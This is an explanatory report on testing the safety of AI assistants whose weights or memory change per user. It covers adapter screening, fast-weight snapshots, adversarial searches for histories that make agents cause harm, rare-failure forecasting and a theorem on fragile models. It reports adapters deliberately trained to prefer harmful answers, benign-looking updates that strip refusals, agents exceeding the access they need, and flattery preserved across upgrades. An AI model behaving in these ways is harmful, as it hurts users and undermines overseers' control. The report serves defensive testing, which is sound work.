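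A check can also change even if the adapters don't. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a model had passed OpenAI's check but failed it after being retrained with the same data, settings and seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. A developer can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred adapters with known results and running each new version of the check on them.

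### Screening adapters by their weights

Testing every adapter still takes a lot of computation. If a good adapter complies with 11% of harmful requests and a bad one with 27%, catching 95% of the bad adapters while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones takes roughly 100 requests per adapter, or 100 million answers for a product with a million adapters. Checking the weights directly doesn't require generating any answers.

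In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested this idea on 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Ten were healthy, meaning their training had rewarded good answers. Paul made another 14 by preference training on pairs of answers, with the labels reversed so that the model learned to prefer the more harmful or less helpful answer. Most of the others came from a method that calculates a change to the weights and inserts it without training.

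For every layer, the software calculated the product BA and split it into directions of change, each with a strength. It then recorded the size of the change, how evenly it was spread over the directions, and how closely the strongest directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple statistical classifier learned from these measurements to tell healthy adapters from altered ones.

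The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen bad adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 1.00 on adapters made by the methods it had seen. A classifier trained on the preference adapters scored 0.00 on adapters made by direct insertion, which it had not seen, because it rated them all as healthier than the adapters it had learned to reject. This failure may be less general than it looks, since the inserted changes had broken the model so badly that it produced only gibberish.

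The perfect score is weak evidence too. The test set had only 11 adapters, with at most five in any category. With no false alarms among five healthy adapters, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, whereas the running example assumes 1%. The healthy adapters were also trained by a different method from the altered ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise preference training. The study included no harmless preference-trained adapters to rule this out.

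The classifier's score was less closely linked to behaviour. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the score and the rate of compliance with harmful requests was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the adapters identically. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Those trained to prefer unhelpful answers had equally suspicious scores but complied with only 15.3%.

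Weight-based screening may still suit personal adapters better than a public collection, because one developer normally trains them all in the same way. The developer could calibrate the screening on adapters that have had the deep test, and use the scores to decide which others to test first. Accidental damage from ordinary user data may change the weights differently from the deliberate damage in this study, so screening should not replace the short test of each adapter's answers until the developer has shown that it finds the same faults as that test.

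### What a certificate of unchanged bits proves

Some developers may want to show that a personal update has left the released model intact. This is easy for an ordinary adapter stored as a separate file, because W never changes. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) achieves something similar for updates to the weights themselves, in models that store each weight in 4 bits.

Such a model stores a whole-number code for each weight and a scale shared by a group of weights. Because weights are rounded, each code covers a range of values, which the paper calls a cell. In a simplified example with a scale of 0.1, code 3 represents 0.30 and covers values from 0.25 to 0.35. An update may move the weight to 0.33, which still rounds to code 3. Moving it to 0.36 would change the code to 4, and the check would fail.

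After an update, software rounds all the weights covered by the method and compares the resulting codes with the released ones. A complete match certifies that no weight has left its cell, the range of values that round to the same code. In one experiment, all 6.9 billion codes matched after each of six updates. The developer can also remove the update by subtracting it, so a tester can be sure that the no-memory baseline is the released model.

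The certificate does not prove that the updated model behaves like the released one, because users get answers from the moved weights. Small changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in behaviour, which is how the method teaches the model new facts. In the same experiment, the model's score on a common-sense reasoning test fell by 8.2 points after the first update, although every code still matched. In another case, training had gone wrong before the software forced the weights back into their cells, and the resulting model would have passed the check even though it could barely predict text.

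Liu and colleagues do not claim that the released model's test results carry over to the updated one. Tests run before an update also provably cannot certify the model after it. A developer who uses such certificates therefore still has to run the same behavioural tests on each user's updated model as on any other adapter.

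## Testing models that update their weights while they run

A personal adapter doesn't change between training runs, so a tester can run every probe on the same file. A model with test-time training, however, updates its fast weights as it processes text. By the end of a long document, it is running on different weights from those the developer released, and a long enough probe can change them again.

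### One update, step by step

In the basic form of test-time training, the model does the following for each token:

1. Its fixed weights turn the token into a *key* and a *value*. The key works like a question and the value like the correct answer.
2. The fast weights predict the value from the key.
3. The software subtracts the value from the prediction, which gives the prediction error.
4. The software moves the fast weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. This is a gradient step.

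The model then uses the changed weights for the next token. With a single weight w, key k, value v and step size η, the update is

new w = w − η(wk − v)k

Suppose the weight starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, and the step size is 0.5. The model predicts 0, so the error is −1 and the weight becomes 0.5. If the same token repeats, the model predicts 0.5, the error is −0.5, and the weight becomes 0.75. If a second user's text has two tokens with a key of 1 and a value of −1, that user's weight ends at −0.75. When the next token has a key of 1, the model predicts 0.75 for the first user and −0.75 for the second, although both started from the same released weight.

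The order of the text matters too. A value of 1 followed by −1 leaves the weight at −0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. A tester who rebuilds a state from a user's history therefore has to replay that history in its original order.

### Two current designs

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts each next token of the text it is reading. The errors in those predictions drive the weight updates, without separate keys and values. About once every 1,000 tokens, the model updates the MLPs, the layers that process each token on its own, in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second MLP that never changes, to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers, which look up earlier tokens, cover only about the most recent 8,000, so older text affects the answer mainly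 through the updated weights.

A model with 3 billion weights that updates them while it runs predicted text slightly better than a model with attention over the whole input, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast. But the updates compress the text and lose details. The model retrieved a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the full-attention model.

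*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for existing models to update some of their weights while they run. These fast weights are the final matrix in some of the MLPs, and the model updates them after each chunk of text. Chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens worked best. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base about 35 billion tokens of extra training, once with this mechanism and once without. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 96.1%.

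This second design adds ηvk to the weight without using the prediction error. In the one-number example, the weight would go from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 and keep growing as long as the text repeated, whereas under the first rule it would approach 1. The test should therefore include long, repetitive inputs, even if they are harmless.

The gains on RULER may not carry over to chat assistants. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the In-Place design on questions about long chat histories, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. Making the updates stronger for passages that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, but making them stronger for passages irrelevant to the question lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 29.6%.

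### Discarded state and kept state

Both designs normally start each new text from the same weights. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights at document boundaries so that one document cannot affect the next. The fast weights then depend only on the input x and are not part of the personal state s. Two users who send the same input get the same weights, and neither keeps a different model afterward.

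A developer can test such a model on an empty account, but only with inputs long enough to trigger an update. If the model updates every 1,000 tokens, a 200-token prompt with a short answer won't trigger one. A release test suite of 2,000 such prompts would test only the starting weights.

Keeping the fast weights between sessions creates a lasting variant of the model for each user. *ProTTT* (Park, Bhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works this way. The system adds a small adapter to a model with 0.6 billion weights and updates the adapter once for every chunk of up to 2,048 tokens in the user's history. The adapter stays fixed while the model answers. When new history arrives, the updates continue from the saved state without processing the old history again.

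No company appears to have announced a product that keeps test-time-trained weights for individual users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember users through stored text. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), coding assistants repeatedly shorten their context without transferring anything to the weights. The paper proposes training an adapter overnight instead.

However, released models already contain related mechanisms. The Qwen3.5 models, on which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *Safin-1*, have layers whose internal state changes as they process text. Tandon and colleagues explain that such layers follow from the same idea of learning to predict values from keys. This state normally lasts for one conversation, but a developer who saved it for the user's next session would create lasting variants without changing the model itself.

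### Why a tester cannot read the state

A tester cannot read fast weights like a memory note, because each update changes many numbers a little and later updates change the same numbers again. Even in the one-number example, a weight of 0.75 could come from two tokens with a value of 1 or one token with a value of 1.5, so the tester can't tell from the final weight what the user wrote.

The tester could ask the model to describe the user, but the answer is unreliable. Park and colleagues did this without showing the model the history, then had GPT-5-mini check the descriptions against that history. With the memory at full strength, the descriptions contained about 7.4 claims on average, of which 2.4 were unsupported by the history and another 0.2 contradicted it. A description may also leave out whatever is causing a fault.

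### Changes to the test procedure

The snapshot protocol for stored memory also works for fast weights, but the snapshot has to include everything the model carries forward. In the end-to-end design, that means the fast weights, the recent tokens still in the attention window, and any tokens that have not yet filled a chunk. After restoring a snapshot, the tester should also check that the model assigns the same probabilities to a known answer as it did before.

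These snapshots can be large. One of the end-to-end models has 760 million weights, of which 88 million are fast weights. At two bytes per weight, a snapshot of the fast weights takes up 176 megabytes, so keeping one for each of 1,000,000 users would take 176 terabytes. Keeping three snapshots from each of 300 test users would take only about 158 gigabytes.

As with stored memory, the tester restores the snapshot before every probe. In the one-number example, a probe with a key of 1 and a value of −1 lowers the first user's weight from 0.75 to −0.125, so without a restore, the next probe would test a model whose weight has the opposite sign. A model with the end-to-end design also learns from the text it generates, so its weights can change partway through an answer of more than 1,000 tokens.

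To check for such changes, the tester compares the fast weights before and after each probe. The two sets should match exactly when updates are off. When updates are on, the tester can measure the change as the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two sets. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses this distance to compare the state a model builds from its own text with the state it builds from the correct text. The distance measures how far the weights moved, but not whether the answers became worse.

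Five comparisons separate the possible causes of a changed answer:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same snapshot, tested twice | Noise in the answers and the scoring |
| Updates on and off during the probe | The effect of updates that the probe or the answer triggers |
| The user's snapshot and the starting fast weights | The effect of the user's history |
| The user's history and harmless text of the same length | Whether the content matters, or any long text would do the same |
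| The starting fast weights and the model without them | The effect of training that all users share |

The first row is what *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test.

The last row matters when a design adds new weights, as Park and colleagues' results show. When predicting users' star ratings, their model was off by an average of 2.10 stars without the adapter, 1.35 with the starting adapter, and 0.77 after learning from the user's history. More than half of the improvement therefore came from weights that are the same for every user. A safety fault could also come from these shared weights, and the developer could then find it without testing any individual user.

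A model that relies on weight updates loses information when they are switched off. If the end-to-end model then fails a question about something 50,000 tokens back, the cause may be that it has no access to the passage. Safety probes should therefore use questions that the model can answer without the earlier text.

For the harmless text, the tester should vary length and content separately. Lengths of 0, 1,500, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens would produce zero, one, about ten and about a hundred updates in the end-to-end design. The content could include ordinary conversation, code, a novel and repetitive text. If the system learns preferences, the tester can also reverse the user's preferences. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a user's past choices between pairs of answers into a reward model's prompt, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected". About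 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, so the model had hardly used the choices. Running a fresh set of updates on the swapped labels would show whether fast weights have learned what the user prefers or only what the user talks about.

In the system by Park and colleagues, a single number scales the adapter's effect. At 0 the model behaves like the released one, and at 1 it uses the full memory. If unsafe answers become more common as the tester raises this number, the user's state is probably the cause.

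For 300 users and 29 probes, running every snapshot with updates on and off takes 17,400 runs. Testing 30 of the snapshots a second time adds 870, and running each probe 100 times on the starting weights adds 2,900. Ten harmless texts at each of three lengths, with each probe run ten times per text, add 8,700. The total is just under 30,000 runs.

### Scoring incoherent answers separately

Updates can weaken safety even when no state is kept. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that updating on plain prompts weakened refusals in several smaller models and had little effect on larger ones.

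Updates can also break a model's ability to write. When Park and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on each user's history for comparison, 74% of the answers ran until they hit the length limit, many of them repeating themselves. Answers from their own system hit the limit 7.3% of the time at full strength and 0.9% at three-quarters strength, while those from the unmodified model never did.

As with adapters, a judge may label incoherent text unsafe. Antonelli and colleagues found that these labels raised the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 13 percentage points, so they counted invalid answers as safe. That is reasonable for measuring harmful answers, but it would make a badly broken assistant look very safe, so a developer should report incoherent answers as a third category.

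Suppose a model with its starting weights gives 25 unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 75. With one user's fast weights, it gives 20 unsafe answers, 50 refusals and 30 incoherent responses. Unsafe answers fall from 25% to 20% of all responses but rise to 29% of coherent ones. The developer needs both figures because this user's model is often useless and may be less safe when it does work.

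### Training safety for different memory states

A developer can also try to train a model to stay safe whatever its memory contains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Safin-1, which saves a copy of its changing internal state every 512 tokens so that later tokens can use the earlier copies. They added a *Safety State* to these copies. It is a set of trained numbers that is the same in every conversation, and the model computes at each token how much to use it. They kept all the other weights fixed during this training.

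The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones. Each request appeared three times, after 0, 512 and 2,048 tokens of harmless conversation, so the model saw it with no saved copies, one copy and several. The researchers also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data for comparison.

| Model | Version | Harmful answers (average of five tests) | Harmless requests refused | Average score on four ability tests |
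|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Before safety training | 6.7% | 8.6% | 71.6% |
| | Safety State | 3.8% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| | LoRA | 5.3% | 13.6% | 69.1% |
| 35 billion weights | Before safety training | 5.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% |
| | Safety State | 2.8% | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| | LoRA | 3.0% | 27.6% | 79.4% |

The Safety State roughly halved the rate of harmful answers and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals than LoRA. It also made the models somewhat less capable, especially the larger one, whose score on a mathematics competition fell from 80.1% to 74.2%.

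These results don't yet show that the safety training holds under different memory states. The paper gives one figure per test and does not break it down by the amount of preceding text. It also doesn't test a model trained only on requests without preceding text, so the benefit of varying the memory is unknown. The tests were in English and did not cover tampering with the state. A tester could fill the main gap by sending the same requests after 0, 512, 2,048 and 20,000 tokens of harmless conversation, with and without the Safety State. The longest setting matters most because it produces about 39 saved copies, far more than the model saw during safety training.

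## Searching for the worst-affected users, and the limits of any guarantee

The tests described so far estimate how many users have a problem. A developer may also want to know how badly the product can fail for a single user. A random sample provides little information about that, so the tester has to search for bad cases, extrapolate from the sample, or build safeguards that work for everyone.

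### What a random sample shows about the worst user

If a tester draws 300 of the assistant's 1,000,000 users at random, the chance of including the single worst-affected user is 0.03%. On average, about 3,300 untested users have a higher failure rate than anyone in the sample. The tester would need to sample 950,000 users to have a 95% chance of including the worst-affected one.

The worst result also changes from sample to sample. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values each, a sample size large enough to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Each new sample had an even chance of having a higher maximum than the previous sample. The worst result in a sample can therefore bound a percentile, but not the result for the worst-affected user.

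### Searching for bad histories

A tester can search for worse cases by changing the histories of badly affected users and keeping the changes that cause more failures. Researchers have used this approach on instructions and single conversations, and a tester could extend it to long histories.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for user behaviour that makes agents fail. A model read conversations between a simulated user and an agent, then rewrote the description of the user to expose more failures. On tasks not used in the search, GPT-5.4's scores fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points.

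The simulated users still had to pursue the assigned goal and give correct facts, because a user who gives wrong information can make a task impossible. Xie and colleagues found serious errors by the simulated user in 28% of the 872 conversations they checked from an older test. In their own search, such errors occurred in at most 2.5% of failed conversations.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, made small changes to harmless instructions for agents that operate a computer. They started with tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs. After up to ten rounds of changes, Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm in 72.5% of attempts on operating-system tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful results they checked. Of 117 confirmed instructions, 35% to 54% also led seven other agents to cause harm, depending on the agent, so an instruction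 that leads one model to cause harm is worth trying on others.

For an assistant with memory, the search could work like this:

1. Start with the sampled accounts that failed most often, and confirm the failures with new probes.
2. Copy each history several times and change one element in each copy. For example, delete a fact, reverse a preference or move an event to an earlier date.
3. Rebuild the memory from each copy and run the probes.
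4. Discard histories that no real user would plausibly have. Keep the ones with the most failures, including some that fail on different probes from the rest.
5. Repeat, then test the final histories on probes that the search never used.

With ten accounts, 30 changes to each and 29 probes, one round takes 8,700 runs, plus the work of rebuilding the memories. Learning from earlier results makes the search more efficient. In tests of meeting assistants, *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found 2.5 times as many failures per question this way as with random questions.

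The last step uses new probes because a history can look worse than it is by chance. Suppose all 300 changed histories have a true failure rate of 10%. If each is tested with 29 probes, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will fail eight or more, an observed failure rate of about 28% or higher.

Once the tester has a bad history, removing parts of it can reveal the cause. Software engineers call this delta debugging, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find what makes a model refuse harmless requests. The software removes parts of the input until removing any other part would make the failure disappear. If one of 64 memory entries is responsible, six rounds of halving will find it. Running 29 probes on each half in every round takes 348 runs. If the failure depends on two entries that end up in different halves, neither half reproduces it, and the software has to remove smaller pieces.

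The cause may also be something the assistant said. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the assistant's earlier replies, then replays the user's later messages as recorded. This shows how much the original reply affected the outcome, as long as the user would have written the same messages after the changed reply.

### What a search proves

A history that repeatedly makes the assistant fail on new probes proves that a fault exists, but doesn't show how common it is. If the failure requires three facts that each apply independently to 1% of users, about one user in a million has all three. If each applies to 20%, about 8,000 in a million do.

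The developer can find out by searching the stored memories for accounts with the same combination. Suppose 2,000 accounts match, and 60 of 300 chosen at random have the fault. Then this combination causes the fault for about 400 users, though others may have it for different reasons.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search may explore the wrong kinds of input or stop before reaching the worst case. A search may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use.

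Software engineers face the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) estimates the remaining risk from the chance that further testing will discover something new. But a search that adapts to its own results biases this estimate, especially early on. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk.

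One kind of search, adaptive multilevel splitting, does estimate how common failures are. Software draws random cases, keeps the worst, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps the worst 10% five times, the final group represents 0.1⁵, or one case in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a version of this on small models. For the estimate to be valid, the copies have to follow the same distribution as real cases at that level of severity. A model that freely rewrites user histories doesn't ensure this, so its results can't show how common failures are.

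### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest cases in a sample. For each query, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. A tester could use the user failure rate instead, and proceed as follows:

1. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of users with a score above ψ.
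3. Extend the line. The score that one user in n exceeds is −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose the line fitted to a sample of 1,000 users passes through the first two rows of this table. The other rows are forecasts.

| One user in... | Has a failure rate of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

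Another of their experiments is closer to personal memory. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 50%.

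Applying the method to users requires accurate failure rates, and 29 probes are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate takes about 3,000 probes per user, or 3 million for 1,000 users. Jones, Tong and colleagues avoided most of these probes by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that this is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer.

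Newer methods measure rare failures with fewer runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a model before and after safety training, reverses and amplifies the difference until failures become common, and calculates the original rate from the results. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Up to about 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and devotes more runs to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. With either method, the tester still has to choose which users and probes to measure.

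The forecast also assumes that the highest scores continue along the same line and that the sample contains the kinds of cases that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be far too low when the sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input. They tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

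Personal state could easily break the second assumption. Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 users have a damaged memory that makes half of the answers they receive fail. A random sample of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of missing all of them. The forecast in the table would then give a failure rate of 4.6% for the worst user in 10,000, when the actual rate is 50%. Faults that affect many users to different degrees are easier to forecast than a separate fault confined to a few accounts.

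Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models with up to 8 billion weights. A later personal update could also change those failures again.

### When one harmless update makes a model unsafe

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a user's weights can change after release, no amount of testing that only queries the released model can guarantee that every later variant will be safe.

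Their definition of safety uses a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an answer. A model with weights θ is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer to the matching input. One update on a dataset V changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L measures the model's error on V and α is the step size. The model is robust to V if it stays aligned after this single update, whatever the step size.

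The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild conditions. A model can be aligned before the update without being robust to it, and querying the model before the update cannot establish that it is robust, even with unlimited queries.

Two models with different weights can give the same answer to every query but respond differently to training, so no query before an update can reveal that difference. For example, suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights 1 and 1, and the second has 0.5 and 2, so both return their input unchanged. Each is then trained to answer 0 for an input of 1, with one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. The first model's weights become 0.9 and 0.9, and it returns 0.81 for the same input. The second model's weights become 0.3 and 1.95, and it returns 0.585.

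The proof assumes that a robust model exists and that a simple neural network can approximate it. It covers one update to the last two layers of a model that outputs a single number, using squared error. The model must make some error on the update data, and two technical conditions exclude special cases in which the update cannot affect the forbidden input in the way the proof needs. Bakman and colleagues state that the argument extends to other measures of error. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers after one update has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden weights.

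To show that this can happen in real language models, they created fragile versions of two small models. The table shows results before and after one update on 32 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
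| Mistral 7B, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

The effect depended on the update data. Other examples from the same collection also made the fragile models unsafe. With examples from a different collection of instructions, most of the effects remained, but the fragile Llama model still answered 52.6% of trivia questions correctly. An update on mathematics problems did little harm, and the fragile Llama model still gave safe answers to 92.3% of harmful requests. A tester who tried only the mathematics update would have missed the problem, so a model that passes after one user's update may still fail after another's.

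The experiments show that such extremely fragile models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces them. The original models stayed stable after nearly all the updates.

### What a developer can still do

The theorem shows that a developer cannot certify later variants by querying the model before the update. The developer can still test each variant afterwards, as the checks on individual adapters do. Another option is to apply updates from a random sample of user histories to copies of the model and test the results. Testing this sample supports a statistical guarantee for users whose updates come from the same population.

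A developer could also inspect the weights, because models that answer identically can still have different weights. The developer could then use the weights to calculate how a proposed update would change the answers. But the limited results of adapter screening show that access to the weights is not enough to test safety reliably.

The developer can also restrict the updates. When Bakman and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth, they no longer saw the effect. The fragile models either failed before the update or barely changed after it. But a small step is not a guarantee, because the proof holds for any step size above zero. A stronger restriction is to limit each user to one adapter from a fixed list, all of which the developer has tested.

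### Does the argument apply to text memory?

The theorem does not apply to text memory, because the weights stay fixed. In the notation F(W, s, x), a new memory s is part of the model's input. A tester can load that memory before release and see how the product will behave with it, as long as the rest of the product stays the same. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) assumes such a product, in which users can influence memory through conversation but can't change the weights, the developer's instructions, the retrieval software or the tool definitions.

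There are still too many possible memories to test. If each of 100 facts may be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing each one once, at a billion runs per second, would take about 40 trillion years. Untested combinations matter because, in tests by Guo and colleagues, harmless memories made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A developer can make the problem smaller by storing structured settings instead of free text. If there are ten settings and each has four permitted values, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Running 29 probes on every combination would take about 30 million runs, which is expensive but possible. The result would cover every memory state, but only for those probes.

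### Guarantees that remain

For most faults in what an assistant says, the developer can offer only a statistical guarantee for the population it sampled. Even if that guarantee holds, a few users may still have severe problems.

A guarantee for every user has to come from a component that personal state cannot change. Suppose an agent can send money only through a payment service that requires the user to confirm the amount and recipient on a separate screen. The agent's memory may contain "act without asking", but the service will still reject any unconfirmed payment. Similarly, a database that returns only the logged-in user's records can prevent the assistant from retrieving anyone else's, whatever it requests.

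Such a check works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that is allowed to run any command on a computer might reach the payment service another way. The software also has to read permissions from a source the agent cannot edit, because the agent's summary of what the user allowed may be wrong. Jones, Zhang and colleagues found that agents do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need, which is a reason to enforce the limit outside the model.

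*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) tested a care system by removing one component at a time. Without the fixed policy check, the system made five forbidden tool calls and skipped all three required hand-offs. Without the memory that held current consent, it made two calls that broke the rules. A permission check can fail if the information it relies on is missing, so it should refuse an action when it can't confirm consent.

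A fixed check is also much easier to test than a language model. If it covers 20 actions, three permission levels and whether the user has confirmed, there are only 120 cases, and the developer can test them all. But a permission check cannot detect incorrect medical advice or flattery, so the developer still has to test a sample of users and search for the worst cases of those harms.

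## Keeping the results valid after release

A test result applies to the accounts, memory software and released model that the tester used, and all three keep changing. Users' histories grow, and in experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, failures usually became more common as histories got longer. Users also move house, fall ill or change jobs, so a memory that was correct in March may mislead the assistant in September. Developers replace the memory software too. Thurrott reports that OpenAI introduced a version called "Dreaming V3" in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% with this version. More stored facts therefore reach the model, including any that make it too agreeable.

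The released model changes often too. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Flash versions of Gemini dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that risk can build up over sessions and memory updates in ways that a one-time test misses. Their position paper reports no measurements, but experiments on model upgrades support part of the argument.

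### What a new model inherits

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured what happens when one model works from another's notes. The study used 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each condensed every history into notes, and then each model answered the questions using its own notes and the other's.

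| Model answering | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 points |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 points |

The average difference is only −1.7 points, but Qwen's loss was large because Llama's notes left out content it needed. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, and rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style did not help. A better model therefore can't make up for what its predecessor left out. When the models instead filled in records with a fixed structure, it hardly mattered which model had written them, though Goyal and Ray had designed that structure around the facts in their histories. The study measured recall, not safety, and neither model was a successor of the other.

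Changing the search software can also cause losses. Many memory systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Converting all passages with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting only half raised it by 5.0. The system gave no error message, because the old and new models produce lists of the same length. A developer can avoid mixing the two by building the new index separately and switching to it once it is complete.

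Personal adapters are harder to carry over. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 users would give a film, then replaced the shared model. Without the personal adapters, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. In one upgrade that kept the model's architecture, the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 18 of the 19 users got worse results.

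One upgrade method uses the old personal model as a teacher. The phone runs the old model on film descriptions from the user's history, records the probability it gives each tag, and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. This kept average accuracy within two points of the old level in all three major upgrades, but 13% to 15% of the answers that had been right became wrong. In the first upgrade, the old model tagged about 54 of every 100 films correctly. The new one got about 8 of those wrong and about 10 others right, so average accuracy rose by two points, but it fell for three users.

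Some of these changes are noise, because repeating the same training changed a user's accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 points on average. The method also tends to preserve the old model's mistakes, so if an adapter had learned to flatter its user, its replacement would probably do the same.

### Comparing users one by one

For the assistant with 1,000,000 users, a developer could test an upgrade like this:

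1. Take snapshots of 300 randomly chosen accounts whose owners have consented, and load each one on the old and the new model.
2. Run the same 29 probes on both, which takes 17,400 runs. Running each probe 100 times without memory on both models adds 5,800.
3. Run the old model on the snapshots a second time, for another 8,700 runs. This shows how many accounts appear to change by chance.
4. Run new probes on every account that seems to have become worse.
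5. Replay about 30 histories through the new product, to see whether the memories it writes itself work better than the inherited ones.

Suppose the confirmed results are:

| | Not affected on the new model | Affected on the new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected on the old model | 289 | 5 | 294 |
| Affected on the old model | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 294 | 6 | 300 |

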